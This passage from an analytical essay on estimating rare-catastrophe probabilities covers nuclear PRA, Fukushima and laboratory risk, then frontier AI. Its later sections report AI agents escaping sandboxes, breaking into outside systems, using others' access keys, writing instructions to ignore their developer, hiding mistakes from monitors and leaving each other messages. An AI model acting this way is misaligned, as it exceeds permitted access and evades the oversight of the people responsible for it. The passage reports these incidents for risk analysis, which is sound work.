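| 10% | 1 in a million | 10 in a million | 100 in a million |

Even the lowest value in the table is more than 300 times Fouchier's figure.

The correction matters much less for larger probabilities. Recent models of US reactors give a mean core damage frequency of 50 in a million per reactor-year. If there is a 1% chance that the models are flawed, and the fallback is the rate of 150 in a million from the worldwide accident count, the estimate rises only to 51 in a million. The lowest claim for a new design is 0.04 in a million. The same 1% chance of a flaw, with the US mean as the fallback, raises that estimate to 0.54 in a million, more than 13 times the claim.

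### Choosing the two inputs

Retractions give a rough idea of how often published arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical journals in which the raw retraction rate was 6 in 100,000 papers. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Simple slips are more common. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. But a rounding error rarely changes a risk estimate a thousandfold, so 11% is too high a rate for the flaws that matter here.

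It helps to consider separately whether the background theory is adequate (T), whether the model applies it adequately to the case (M) and whether the calculation is correct (C):

P(A) = P(T) · P(M|T) · P(C)

The model failed in the US nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954. The designers understood the physics but left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The model is usually the weakest of the three for reactors and laboratories too. Critics have already identified a specific fault in Fouchier's estimate, which multiplies the failure probabilities of safeguards that can fail together. A reader who accepts that criticism should put the chance of a flaw far above 1%.

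The other input, the risk if the argument is flawed, is harder to choose. Ord and colleagues developed their method for particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. They used an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths, which for 6.5 billion people allows a total probability of disaster of 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a value that low without a further argument.

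That puts too much of the burden on the safety report. If the report is flawed, the estimate should return to what it would have been without the report, because a flawed proof of safety is not evidence of danger. One of their own examples shows this. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, in New York State, put the chance that it would produce a planet-destroying form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the argument, which had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Anyone alive to ask the question would be on a planet that had survived, even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected upper limit was 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original.

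There is no record of accidents that destroyed planets, so the fallback estimate for a collider is largely guesswork. Laboratories and reactors have cruder estimates to fall back on, so the formula is more useful for them than for the collider case that inspired it.

### Objections and remedies

When a claimed probability is extremely small, doubt about the argument behind it tends to raise the estimate, because almost any alternative is higher, though doubt could in principle lower it too. One objection is that this method would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous. A laboratory escape is different because an infected worker is an obvious mechanism.

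The method also applies to doubt about the method itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and that readers should take published figures at face value. In the Fouchier example, the remaining 10% weight on 1 in a million still gives a probability of 1 in 10 million, more than 3,000 times his figure.

A very small probability can deserve trust when the mechanism behind it is simple and well understood, as with the odds of winning a lottery. At the other extreme, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk, put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 1 in 10^40. Any realistic chance of a flaw in the reasoning behind that estimate would be far larger than the estimate itself.

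Mangano's published analysis with Steven Giddings makes a better case without giving a probability at all. It combines three arguments:

- Several physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once.
- A black hole that did not evaporate would probably keep its electric charge. The Earth would then have stopped similar black holes made by cosmic rays, and it has survived them.
- A stable, uncharged black hole would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or belong to a type that would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

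If three arguments each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the probability that all three failed would be 1 in a million. An additional 1 in 1,000 chance of a single mistake that defeated all three would raise that probability to about 1 in 1,000. Independent arguments help because they are less likely to share a mistake, just as generators of different makes are less likely to share a defect.

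Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculation and having one team look for flaws in another's work. They favour models that also predict smaller, more common failures, as a reactor PRA does, because analysts can test those predictions.

### Sequences left out of the model

In a PRA, the flaw may be a missing accident sequence. According to Siu and colleagues, completeness uncertainty arises because analysts deliberately exclude some subjects, such as sabotage, and fail to think of others.

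Readers can sometimes correct for a known exclusion. A French study around 1990 found that core damage could, under some conditions, be about as frequent during shutdown and low-power operation as at full power. For such a plant, a study limited to full power would give only about half the total frequency. Readers can also use precursors to correct an estimate. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that models missed 30% of significant precursors. If the missed ones were as dangerous as the rest, dividing the modelled frequency by 0.7 would correct for them, but this would raise the estimate only about 1.4-fold. It also cannot account for a disaster with no recorded precursors.

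The accident at Fukushima Daiichi was such a disaster for most modellers, although they had the information to foresee it. TEPCO, the plant's owner, originally designed it for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on the highest level measured after the 1960 Chilean earthquake. In 2002 the company raised the figure to between 5.4 and 6.1 metres, using a new method from Japan's civil engineers. Between 2007 and 2009, an analysis that assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima predicted a wave of about 15 metres. An IAEA report, as summarised by ICSF, found that neither TEPCO nor the regulator acted promptly on it.

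*Evaluation Of External Hazards Needs To Be Improved, Says NEA Fukushima Report* (Dalton, 2016) recounts that the Nuclear Energy Agency found no previously unknown starting events or accident sequences at Fukushima. The failure was in judging what to study. *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake*, a review by NRC staff (Siu, Compton and colleagues, 2016), similarly reports that PRA specialists had generally discounted external floods before 2011, and that many organisations had concentrated on failures inside the plant.

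Leaving out one cause of accidents can make an estimate far too low. Suppose a model gives a core damage frequency of 10 in a million per year but omits tsunamis. If a wave tops the sea wall once in 1,000 years and half of such waves melt the core, tsunamis add 500 in a million per year. The true total is then 51 times the modelled one, and better data on pumps would correct almost none of the error.

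Models can also miss combinations of less extreme events. At Onagawa, another Japanese plant hit in 2011, the earthquake cut several outside power lines. The tsunami then surged past a barrier and caused significant flooding, even though it stayed below the level of the site. An analyst who studied only waves higher than the site would have missed this combination.

### Whether the rate is constant

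In *On the Optimistic Bias of Core Damage Frequency*, Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) object to the concept of core damage frequency itself, which they define as the long-run average number of core damage events per year at one reactor. This average settles at a constant only if both the initiating events and the safeguards reach a steady state. At a real plant they may never do so, because the climate changes, earthquakes trigger other earthquakes, and engineers keep correcting newly discovered faults.

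They also object to how analysts calculate the rate. In their account, a PRA multiplies λ, the average rate of initiating events, by u, the average fraction of time for which the safeguards are unavailable. The correct formula has another term:

CDF = λu + c

Here c is the covariance between the rate of initiating events and the unavailability of the safeguards, averaged over time. It is positive if initiating events tend to occur when the safeguards are down, or if the events themselves disable the safeguards. Wortman and colleagues argue that c can't be negative, because an initiating event may break a safeguard but won't repair one. The usual product is therefore either correct or too low. They cite Fukushima, where by their count the plant lost 12 of its 13 emergency diesel generators.

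Suppose, with invented numbers, that storms fill a tenth of the year. The plant loses outside power at a rate of 0.3 per year during storms and 0.022 per year otherwise, which averages 0.05. The backup system is unavailable 1% of the time during storms and 0.1% otherwise, an average of 0.19%. Multiplying the two averages gives

0.05 × 0.0019 = 95 in a million per reactor-year.

Treating stormy and calm periods separately gives

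0.1 × 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.022 × 0.001 ≈ 320 in a million per reactor-year.

The usual product is too low by a factor of more than three. But an analyst who treats storm outages as a separate group in the event tree gets the higher figure directly. PRAs of earthquakes also estimate how often the shaking breaks the safeguards. The objection therefore applies to dependence the analyst has missed, and Wortman and colleagues overstate the problem when they say the bias cannot be fixed. Their claim about the direction of the bias is also doubtful, since operators can postpone generator repairs when a storm is coming. US rules already require owners to assess and manage the risk of maintenance.

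Gradual change in the rate matters less. If the frequency of core damage across the US fleet fell steadily from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 per year over 20 years, the probability of at least one accident in that period would be 14%. Assuming the starting rate throughout would give 18%, and the final rate 10%. Those errors are small compared with the usual tenfold ranges for core damage frequencies.

The accident record sets a rough limit on the bias from missed dependence. The worldwide count of three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is three times the number expected from the recent US mean, and the top of the count's 95% range is about nine times that number. If US models describe the world's reactors reasonably well, their combined bias from all sources is probably less than tenfold on average. The comparison is crude because the count includes older plants and foreign designs. A new design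 with a claimed frequency of 0.04 in a million has no accident record to check the claim against, and a missed dependence could add far more than the claimed frequency.

Wortman and colleagues want regulators to stop using core damage frequency and rely on prescriptive rules instead. Fukushima only weakly supports that change, because TEPCO had designed the plant for a wave of a fixed height, much as a prescriptive rule would require, and the height it chose was too low.

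### Ranking risks without trusting the total

Other critics doubt formal risk analysis in general. Undark quotes a 1991 book by the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, who called actual risk estimates "always very rough and imprecise" and argued that some of the most important aspects of a hazard cannot be quantified. Daniel Rozell, a researcher at Stony Brook University, stresses that an analysis contains many hidden assumptions and says that reasonable, well-informed people can draw entirely different conclusions from the same data, as Fouchier and his critics did with the CDC's reports.

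Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who advised the US government on its review of pathogen research, thought Gryphon Scientific had done a conscientious job but doubted that the data could support a formal analysis. The report was also too long and complex, at 1,021 pages, for outsiders to audit. Fischhoff adds that companies and regulators under pressure to give a number can often find a well-meaning contractor to produce one. Rozell wonders whether the review was for show, since the government resumed funding a year later under a process that he thought had changed little. Casagrande now wonders whether a two-page summary of specific risks and benefits would have been more useful.

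Defenders of PRA reply that its main purpose is to find and compare weaknesses. Siu and colleagues say that a PRA does not predict the next accident, just as knowing that 7 is the most likely total of two dice does not predict the next roll. Analysts doing a PRA must search systematically for what could go wrong and compare pipe breaks, fires and hurricanes on one scale. For example, the NRC relaxed its rules on controlling flammable gas in some types of containment after PRAs showed that the rules would not be effective in the accidents that contributed most to the risk. That decision did not depend on knowing the exact total risk. TEPCO's own engineers, Souma, Imai and colleagues, now similarly describe the purpose of PRA as finding a plant's vulnerabilities and choosing safety improvements.

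This defence is persuasive, but rankings can be wrong too. A model that omitted tsunamis would have led TEPCO to spend its money on lesser dangers. Rankings are also distorted when an analyst is more cautious about some risks than others. An analyst who assumes that every flood above a certain height melts the core will overrate a higher wall relative to watertight buildings or faster repairs. Siu, Compton and colleagues call making this kind of assumption "game over" modelling.

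Some decisions need an absolute figure, such as whether to allow a dangerous kind of research at all. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk from AI, argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise, contested probabilities from experts, because doing nothing is also a choice. This answers the objection that risk estimates are rough, provided the decision-maker treats them as rough. If the right decision is the same at 1 in a million as at 1 in 10,000, the decision-maker doesn't need to know which is correct. Otherwise, they need better evidence or a choice that would be acceptable at either value.

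### A checklist for a published rate

These questions apply to any published rate, and the answers help a reader judge how likely the argument is to be flawed.

- **Which event?** Find the exact endpoint, such as core damage, a large release, an infection or a pandemic. Labels can mislead. The National Academies note that people often call a Level 3 study "full-scope", yet it is not always clear whether that includes a full treatment of external events.
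- **Which unit?** Check that the accidents and the exposure come from the same group of facilities. Convert rates per worker, per laboratory and per organisation to one unit before comparing them.
- **Where does each factor come from?** Mark each one as measured at similar facilities, borrowed from another field or assumed, then repeat the calculation without the assumed reductions. Removing Fouchier's two factors of 100 raises his result from 3 in 100 billion to 3 in 10 million.
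- **Which factors are independent?** Look for one event, fault or mistake that could defeat several safeguards, and estimate its probability separately before multiplying the rest.
- **Which sequences are missing?** Look for shutdown periods, outside hazards, combinations of hazards and deliberate acts. Find out who decided to leave them out, and on what evidence.
- **Who made the estimate, and for what decision?** Ord and colleagues warn that advocates may be biased towards finding safety and protesters towards finding danger. Fouchier was assessing his own laboratory, and Klotz opposes nearly all research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. The purpose matters as well, because analysts often use deliberately pessimistic assumptions to decide which sequences need closer study, and the resulting figures may be too high for comparing two designs.

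## Choosing a unit for frontier AI: training run, developer-year or hour of use

Developers, lawmakers and researchers have not agreed on which event to count or which unit of exposure to use for frontier AI, so an analyst has to choose both and show how the choices affect the estimate.

### Three possible events

People most want to prevent a catastrophe, but the threshold for one varies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous AI capabilities, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A 2026 Illinois law on frontier AI sets a much lower threshold, which MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* summarises as mass casualties or more than $1 billion of property damage. An attack that destroyed $20 billion of property and killed nobody would meet the Illinois threshold but not OpenAI's.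 Nobody knows whether losses from AI have the same heavy tail as the costs of nuclear accidents, but if they do, raising the threshold 200-fold, from $1 billion to $200 billion, would cut the number of events to about 5%.

The analyst also has to decide when an AI system caused the event. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, count a catastrophe if it would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of the developer's AI systems, or of systems that originated with the developer. This includes human misuse. The definition is sensible but hard to apply, because someone has to judge whether attackers would have failed without the model's help.

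Two lesser events are easier to observe. Loss of containment means that an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) escapes its sandbox, the closed computing environment in which a developer trains or tests it. Unauthorised action on outside systems means that an agent acts on another organisation's computers or services without permission.

Unlike exposure, infection and escape in a laboratory, these events do not follow one another in sequence. An agent with permission to browse the web can misuse an outside service without escaping. An agent can also escape and do no apparent damage, as one did at OpenAI in September 2026 when it got past the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Human misuse might cause a catastrophe without any escape. Multiplying the number of escapes by the chance that an escape leads to disaster would therefore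 cover only some of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

### Counting training runs

A training run is one continuous process of fitting a model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which usually follows, it attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. A model in RL may already be working as an agent with tools, so an accident can happen before training ends. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the risks begin during development, not only when people adopt the product. It compares a takeover by a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) with a reactor meltdown, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of such a disaster are less clear than for nuclear power.

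The great advantage of the training run as a unit is that a developer can decide not to continue it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The European Union's AI Act also has a rule based on training, which presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

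Rules of this kind only have to identify when a developer must present evidence. To calculate a rate, an analyst must also be able to count the runs and treat them as alike.

Training runs are already difficult to count. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had deceived users more often than its predecessor in tests and had pushed ahead without asking their permission. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further RL runs, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If one pretraining run leads to four RL runs, an analyst could count one run or five. The EU threshold doesn't settle which count to use, because it applies to all the computation that went into a model, however many runs that took.

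Runs also differ greatly in size. In August 2026 OpenAI put its largest planned RL run on hold and continued with smaller ones (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). Counting runs gives them all the same weight, although OpenAI evidently did not think them equally dangerous.

The most serious problem with using the training run as the unit is that the model's risk continues after the run ends. OpenAI's proposal covers only RL training and, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, leaves out both internal and external deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages: research in sandboxes, practical work by the company's own employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Counting only accidents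 during training misses the second and third stages. If an analyst instead counts everything a model ever does, the result is closer to a rate per reactor built than a rate per reactor-year, and the newest models will have had the least time to cause harm. Thirty models with an average of six months in use provide only 15 model-years of experience.

Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by stating the risk per deployment window, the period for which a developer has permission to operate a system in a given setting. Extending the window requires a new assessment. Their example of an acceptable limit is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per window, but the meaning of that figure depends on how long the window lasts. If six developers each renew every three months, there are 24 windows in a year, and the limit allows

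1 − 0.999^24 ≈ 2.4% per year.

With windows of a whole year, the same limit allows about 0.6%.

The setting matters as much as the length. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, so a case written for a sealed sandbox provides little evidence about the same model on a customer's computer. Researchers at Anthropic, another leading developer, have written that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system. They sketched such arguments but did not try to specify a full one.

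### Counting developer-years

A developer-year covers everything one company does in a year, including what it does between training a model and releasing it. Companies are also easier to count than training runs, at least while only a few work at the frontier.

Illinois has the clearest annual rule, in the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, which similar laws in California and New York do not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the first audits to 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Each developer must also publish a safety framework and update it annually.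 According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must address risks from a company's internal use of its own models, which OpenAI's training proposal leaves out.

The audits test whether a company complies with the law, not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. They could still help to produce a rate, because an auditor who returns every year could record how many training runs the company did, how long its agents worked and what access they had. Outsiders have almost none of this information now.

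The developer-year, even more than the laboratory-year, treats very different amounts of work as equal. A company that trains one model in a year and shows it to a few researchers adds as much to the count as one that trains ten and serves hundreds of millions of people. The amount of work may also differ greatly from year to year at the same company. OpenAI stopped much of its work for parts of 2026, and in August, by its own account, "a significant number of workloads" were still waiting for better security. An analyst can adjust for these differences only by counting the work itself.

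Developer-years also accumulate slowly. If six companies work at the frontier, they add six a year. They would need 300 developer-years without a given event to show from experience alone that its rate is below 1% per developer-year, and that would take 50 years.

### Counting hours of agent use

Hours of use are the AI equivalent of the person-hours that one US research institute counted in its BSL-3 laboratories. They track the opportunities for an accident more closely than runs or years do. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the best evidence for this. It describes OpenAI's internal trial of a model trained for long tasks, which has more opportunities to take unwanted actions because it works for longer. During the trial the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access until it had built new tests and better monitoring.

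Companies rarely publish these hours, but they could probably measure them. Help Net Security reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was monitoring all RL training and evaluations in which models above a certain capability level used tools. A company that monitors all of this activity should be able to say how much there was.

The risk in an hour of use, however, varies with the model's access and speed. An agent with no network connection has fewer ways to cause harm than one with an employee's passwords. A model that works five times as fast takes five times as many actions in an hour, so counting actions may be better than counting hours. The analyst would need separate rates for different kinds of access, much as a biosafety analyst would separate BSL-2 work from BSL-4 work.

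Many hours of use can also provide less evidence than they seem to, because copies of one model share all its flaws. A million copies working for one hour each would reveal a common failure, but not one that appears only after a full day's work. Use can also grow so quickly that past experience is always small by comparison. If agents have worked for a million hours without some event, the upper bound on its rate is 3 per million hours, so a developer that runs them for 100 million hours in the next year could still see as many as 300 such events.

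A training run is therefore the right unit for deciding whether to continue training, and a developer-year is the right unit for estimating a company's total risk. An analyst comparing how often minor incidents occur between models or over time needs hours or actions, grouped by the access the agents had.

### What a record without catastrophe proves

Suppose that developers have completed 30 training runs at the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, and that none has led to a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate is

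3/30 = 10% per run.

Six companies working at the frontier for four years have 24 developer-years between them. If none of those years brought a catastrophe, the bound is

3/24 = 12.5% per developer-year.

These counts are round figures, and the true number of runs may well be higher, but even 300 runs would only give a bound of 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 per run, developers would need 30,000 comparable runs without a catastrophe, which would take 300 years at 100 runs a year.

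The upper bound for developer-years rules out very little. At 12.5% per developer-year, six companies would have a 53% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in the next year. Four years without a catastrophe are not enough on their own to exclude a chance that high with 95% confidence. This does not make 53% a reasonable forecast, because it comes from an upper bound rather than a best estimate.

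A Bayesian calculation shows who should learn something from the record. Take the gamma prior used for reactors, with α set to 0.5. An analyst who began with a mean of 5% per developer-year has a β of 10, and after 24 clean developer-years the mean falls to

0.5 / (10 + 24) ≈ 1.5%.

An analyst who started with a mean rate of 1 in 10,000 has a β of 5,000. The updated mean is 0.5/5,024, still almost exactly 1 in 10,000. The clean record is therefore evidence against a high rate, but analysts cannot use it to choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million.

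### Why old runs are poor evidence

All these bounds assume that every run carried the same risk. This is the least believable of the Poisson assumptions for frontier AI, because developers carry out new runs to produce more capable models. OpenAI similarly doubts that safety cases for frontier AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

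A simple example shows the effect. Let the 30 runs belong to five generations of six, and suppose that the rate of catastrophe doubles with each generation, from r to 2r, 4r, 8r and 16r. The expected number of catastrophes over all 30 runs is

6 × (r + 2r + 4r + 8r + 16r) = 186r.

Because no catastrophe has occurred, this total can be at most about 3, which limits r to 1.6%. The rate for the newest generation can then be as high as 26%, which is a 23% chance of catastrophe per run. The rate for the next generation is 32r, so the chance per run can be as high as 40%. The bound was 10% with a constant rate.

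The rate may also have jumped instead of rising steadily. A model that can't plan or carry out a serious attack has practically no chance of causing a catastrophe by that route, so its clean record can't be used to estimate the risk from a model that can. If only the last three of the 30 models were capable enough to matter, the relevant record is three runs. The rule of three is inaccurate for so few runs, but the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 63% per run.

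A rate estimated from old training runs could also be too high for new ones. Developers have added monitoring, isolation and training against bad behaviour, and if these safeguards improve faster than the models become dangerous, the rate should fall. The record contains no catastrophes, so analysts cannot use it to test whether the rate is rising or falling.

One remedy is to compare only models of similar capability. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies be required to show they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This makes capability a third possible trigger, besides training runs and calendar dates. They favour perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts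 the continuation of a text, as the main yardstick, together with other tests.

The proposal would help to decide which runs to group together, but its measure is weak. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. The values OpenAI published come from its own internal code, and outsiders can't check them. Even with a perfect measure, analysts would lack data for the rate they most need, the one for the most capable models, because the number of comparable runs returns to zero every time a developer passes a threshold.

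### Catastrophes that leave no observers

A record can also be clean because a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to count it, so anyone who counts past AI catastrophes will find none of that kind, whether they are common or rare. The same problem affects the safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider.

The correction depends on what share of catastrophes would leave no survivors. Call that share e, and let p be the probability of any catastrophe per run. Among worlds in which people are still alive after n runs, the probability of a clean record is

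((1 − p) / (1 − ep))^n

With e = 0, this is the ordinary formula. With e = 50% and 30 runs, the expression falls to 5% when p is about 17%, compared with 10% when e = 0. With e = 100%, it equals 1 for every p below 1, so a clean record provides no evidence about p.

Philosophers dispute whether to correct for survival in this way, but the answer matters only for human extinction or something close to it. People would survive to record a cyberattack that did $1 billion of damage, or even an attack that killed a million people, and most definitions in use count both as catastrophes. The rapid change in the models weakens the 30-run record far more than this survival effect does.

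### Counting the incidents of 2026

Incidents short of catastrophe have happened often enough to count. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, contains six reports of misaligned behaviour and a policy for disclosing more. Several other incidents at the company became public during the summer and autumn. The table lists seven OpenAI incidents, with the dates they happened and became known.

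| Incident at OpenAI | Happened | Became public | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model uploaded a file so that it could cite it as a source | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 | Unauthorised outside action |
| Agents wrote thousands of posts on a disused German wiki | Spring 2026 | 4 September 2026 | Unauthorised outside action |
| Agents shared a spreadsheet through a public website | April 2026 | 16 September 2026 | Unauthorised outside action |
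| A model used other people's access keys without permission | 15 May 2026 | 16 September 2026 | Unauthorised outside action |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models | July 2026 | July 2026 | Loss of containment and unauthorised outside action |
| A model added instructions to its own working notes, including one to ignore its developer | 18 July 2026 | 16 September 2026 | Neither |
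| An agent got past internet restrictions to query a public chatbot | September 2026 | September 2026 | Loss of containment |

The other two reports of 16 September describe agents that hid mistakes and agents that left each other messages in an internal software store. Neither report involves either kind of event in the table. Only three of the "six incidents" in the headline touched outside systems at all, so the headline figure is not a count of break-ins.

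Anthropic also disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests dating back to April. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI among the developers that reported similar incidents months after they happened.

Five of the OpenAI incidents in the table involved an escape or an outside system and happened in the first nine months of 2026. That is a rate of 6.7 per developer-year, with a Poisson interval of about 2 to 16. The count depends on what the company chose to publish, and the interval does not account for that. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* records OpenAI's warning that the six reports do not show how often misalignment occurs. The list above also omits a recent intrusion at the software service RubyGems.

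SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. This could count as one incident or 17,000. One is the better count for estimating the chance of another such episode, for the same reason that Fukushima counts as one accident. The number of posts would matter for estimating how much damage an episode does.

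OpenAI has published one true rate, which covers the summaries that agents write to continue a long job. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors found instructions to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries they checked. The figure for GPT-6 Astra was 0.27%, about one-eighth as high.

The risk also depends on whether it is measured per summary or per job. If a long job produced 50 summaries, each with the same independent risk, the chance of at least one bad summary would be 66% for the older model (1 − 0.9785^50) and 13% for the newer one. Neither figure includes instructions that the monitors missed.

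Testers outside the companies can report failures as a share of a known number of attempts. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing frontier models, counted unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test attempts, or 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%. The interval treats the attempts as independent, so it is too narrow if many of them repeated the same task with the same model. The rate also applies only to the models, tasks and permissions in that test. Testers often choose conditions in which failures are common enough to study, so a developer would have to measure the rate in ordinary use separately.

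### Late reports, shared causes and reactions

Incidents take time to enter the record. According to Mediafax's dates, OpenAI discovered the misuse of access keys ten days after it happened, and the public learned of it after 124 days. For the added instructions, the delays were 22 and 60 days. The oldest case took about 11 months to become public. An analyst who counted 2026's incidents in August would therefore have missed most of those in the table, and any autumn count of the summer's incidents is probably still too low.

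Some incidents might never have entered the record without outsiders. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI knew about the wiki and chose not to disclose it, and that it acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had reported them. OpenAI said the wiki activity did not amount to a security incident, so its choice of what to count as an event affected the record before any analyst saw it.

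The new policy should shorten the delay. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It set no timetable for complex cases, which are likely to include the most serious ones. The number of reports may then rise sharply for reasons unrelated to the models, as reports of releases from US laboratories did when the laboratories became more aware of their duty to report them.

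Better monitoring has the same effect. Suppose a company's agents take 100 unauthorised actions in one year and its monitors catch 20% of them. The next year, better safeguards cut the number to 50, but improved monitors catch 80%. The reported count doubles from 20 to 40 even though the danger has halved. OpenAI extended its monitoring and its isolation of agents at the same time, so an outsider can't separate the effects of the two changes using the number of reports alone.

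Incidents at different companies are not necessarily independent either. If two developers hire the same contractor to build their tests, one wrong network setting can cause breaches at both. An analyst should count these as one cause and not treat the second breach as fresh evidence of a high rate across the industry. Disclosures seldom give enough detail to show whether incidents share a cause, so an analyst should ask who ran each test before pooling the results.

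Developers also respond to incidents, and their responses change the rate the analyst is trying to measure. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused RL training on its latest models for two weeks, and by November it held that developers should train frontier models with no live connection to the internet, a precaution that would have prevented several of the incidents in the table. The Poisson model assumes that one accident leaves the chance of the next unchanged, which is false here.

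InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks in 2026 but said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. An analyst who treated every delay as a response to an accident would overstate how strongly accidents influence developers.

### Whether the incidents are precursors

Analysts use a reactor's risk model to calculate the chance that a precursor would have gone on to core damage. For AI agents nobody has a tested model that gives the chance of going on to catastrophe, and the result depends almost entirely on that number. If each of the five OpenAI incidents had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going on to a catastrophe, the method for reactors would give

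5 × 0.001 / 0.75 ≈ 0.7% per developer-year.

If the chance was 1 in 10 million, the result is 0.7 in a million. Both calculations use the same incidents, and the incident reports give no reason to prefer either.

There is a reasonable case for calling at least some of these incidents precursors. In the Hugging Face break-in, agents got through the barriers OpenAI was relying on and harmed another organisation. Many accounts of how an AI system might cause a catastrophe include a step like this. OpenAI has since written that it should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models.

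The case against is that the agents were only trying to answer a test question, finish a spreadsheet or find a source to cite. None of the reports describes an agent that tried to cause widespread harm. OpenAI attributed the spreadsheet incident partly to a faulty file system, which it then repaired. Such an incident may resemble a pinhole in the outer layer of a laboratory glove, which is worth recording but very rarely leads to an infection.

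The first argument is stronger for the escapes, because a barrier that fails against an agent with a harmless aim could also fail against one with a dangerous aim, which would probably try harder. But each escape did not necessarily carry a meaningful chance of catastrophe, since the agent would also have needed the ability to do great damage and enough time before someone stopped it. Researchers can still use incidents to estimate how often one barrier fails, even if nobody knows what would have happened next.

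Incident counts are useful for testing specific claims about safeguards. Suppose a developer claimed that its agents took unsanctioned actions in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts under the conditions of the UK institute's test. At a rate of 1%, 122 attempts would produce an average of 1.2 such actions, and the chance of seeing ten or more would be less than 1 in a million. The claim would be wrong, however likely or unlikely those actions were to lead to a catastrophe.

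## Modelling an AI catastrophe that has not happened

An analyst can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened by combining the probabilities of the failures that would lead to it. Norman Rasmussen's team did this for core melts in 1975, when no US plant of the relevant types had ever had one. The method is harder to apply to AI, because a model has no pumps and valves with separate failure records, and experts have to supply many of the numbers by judgement.

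### Listing the hazards

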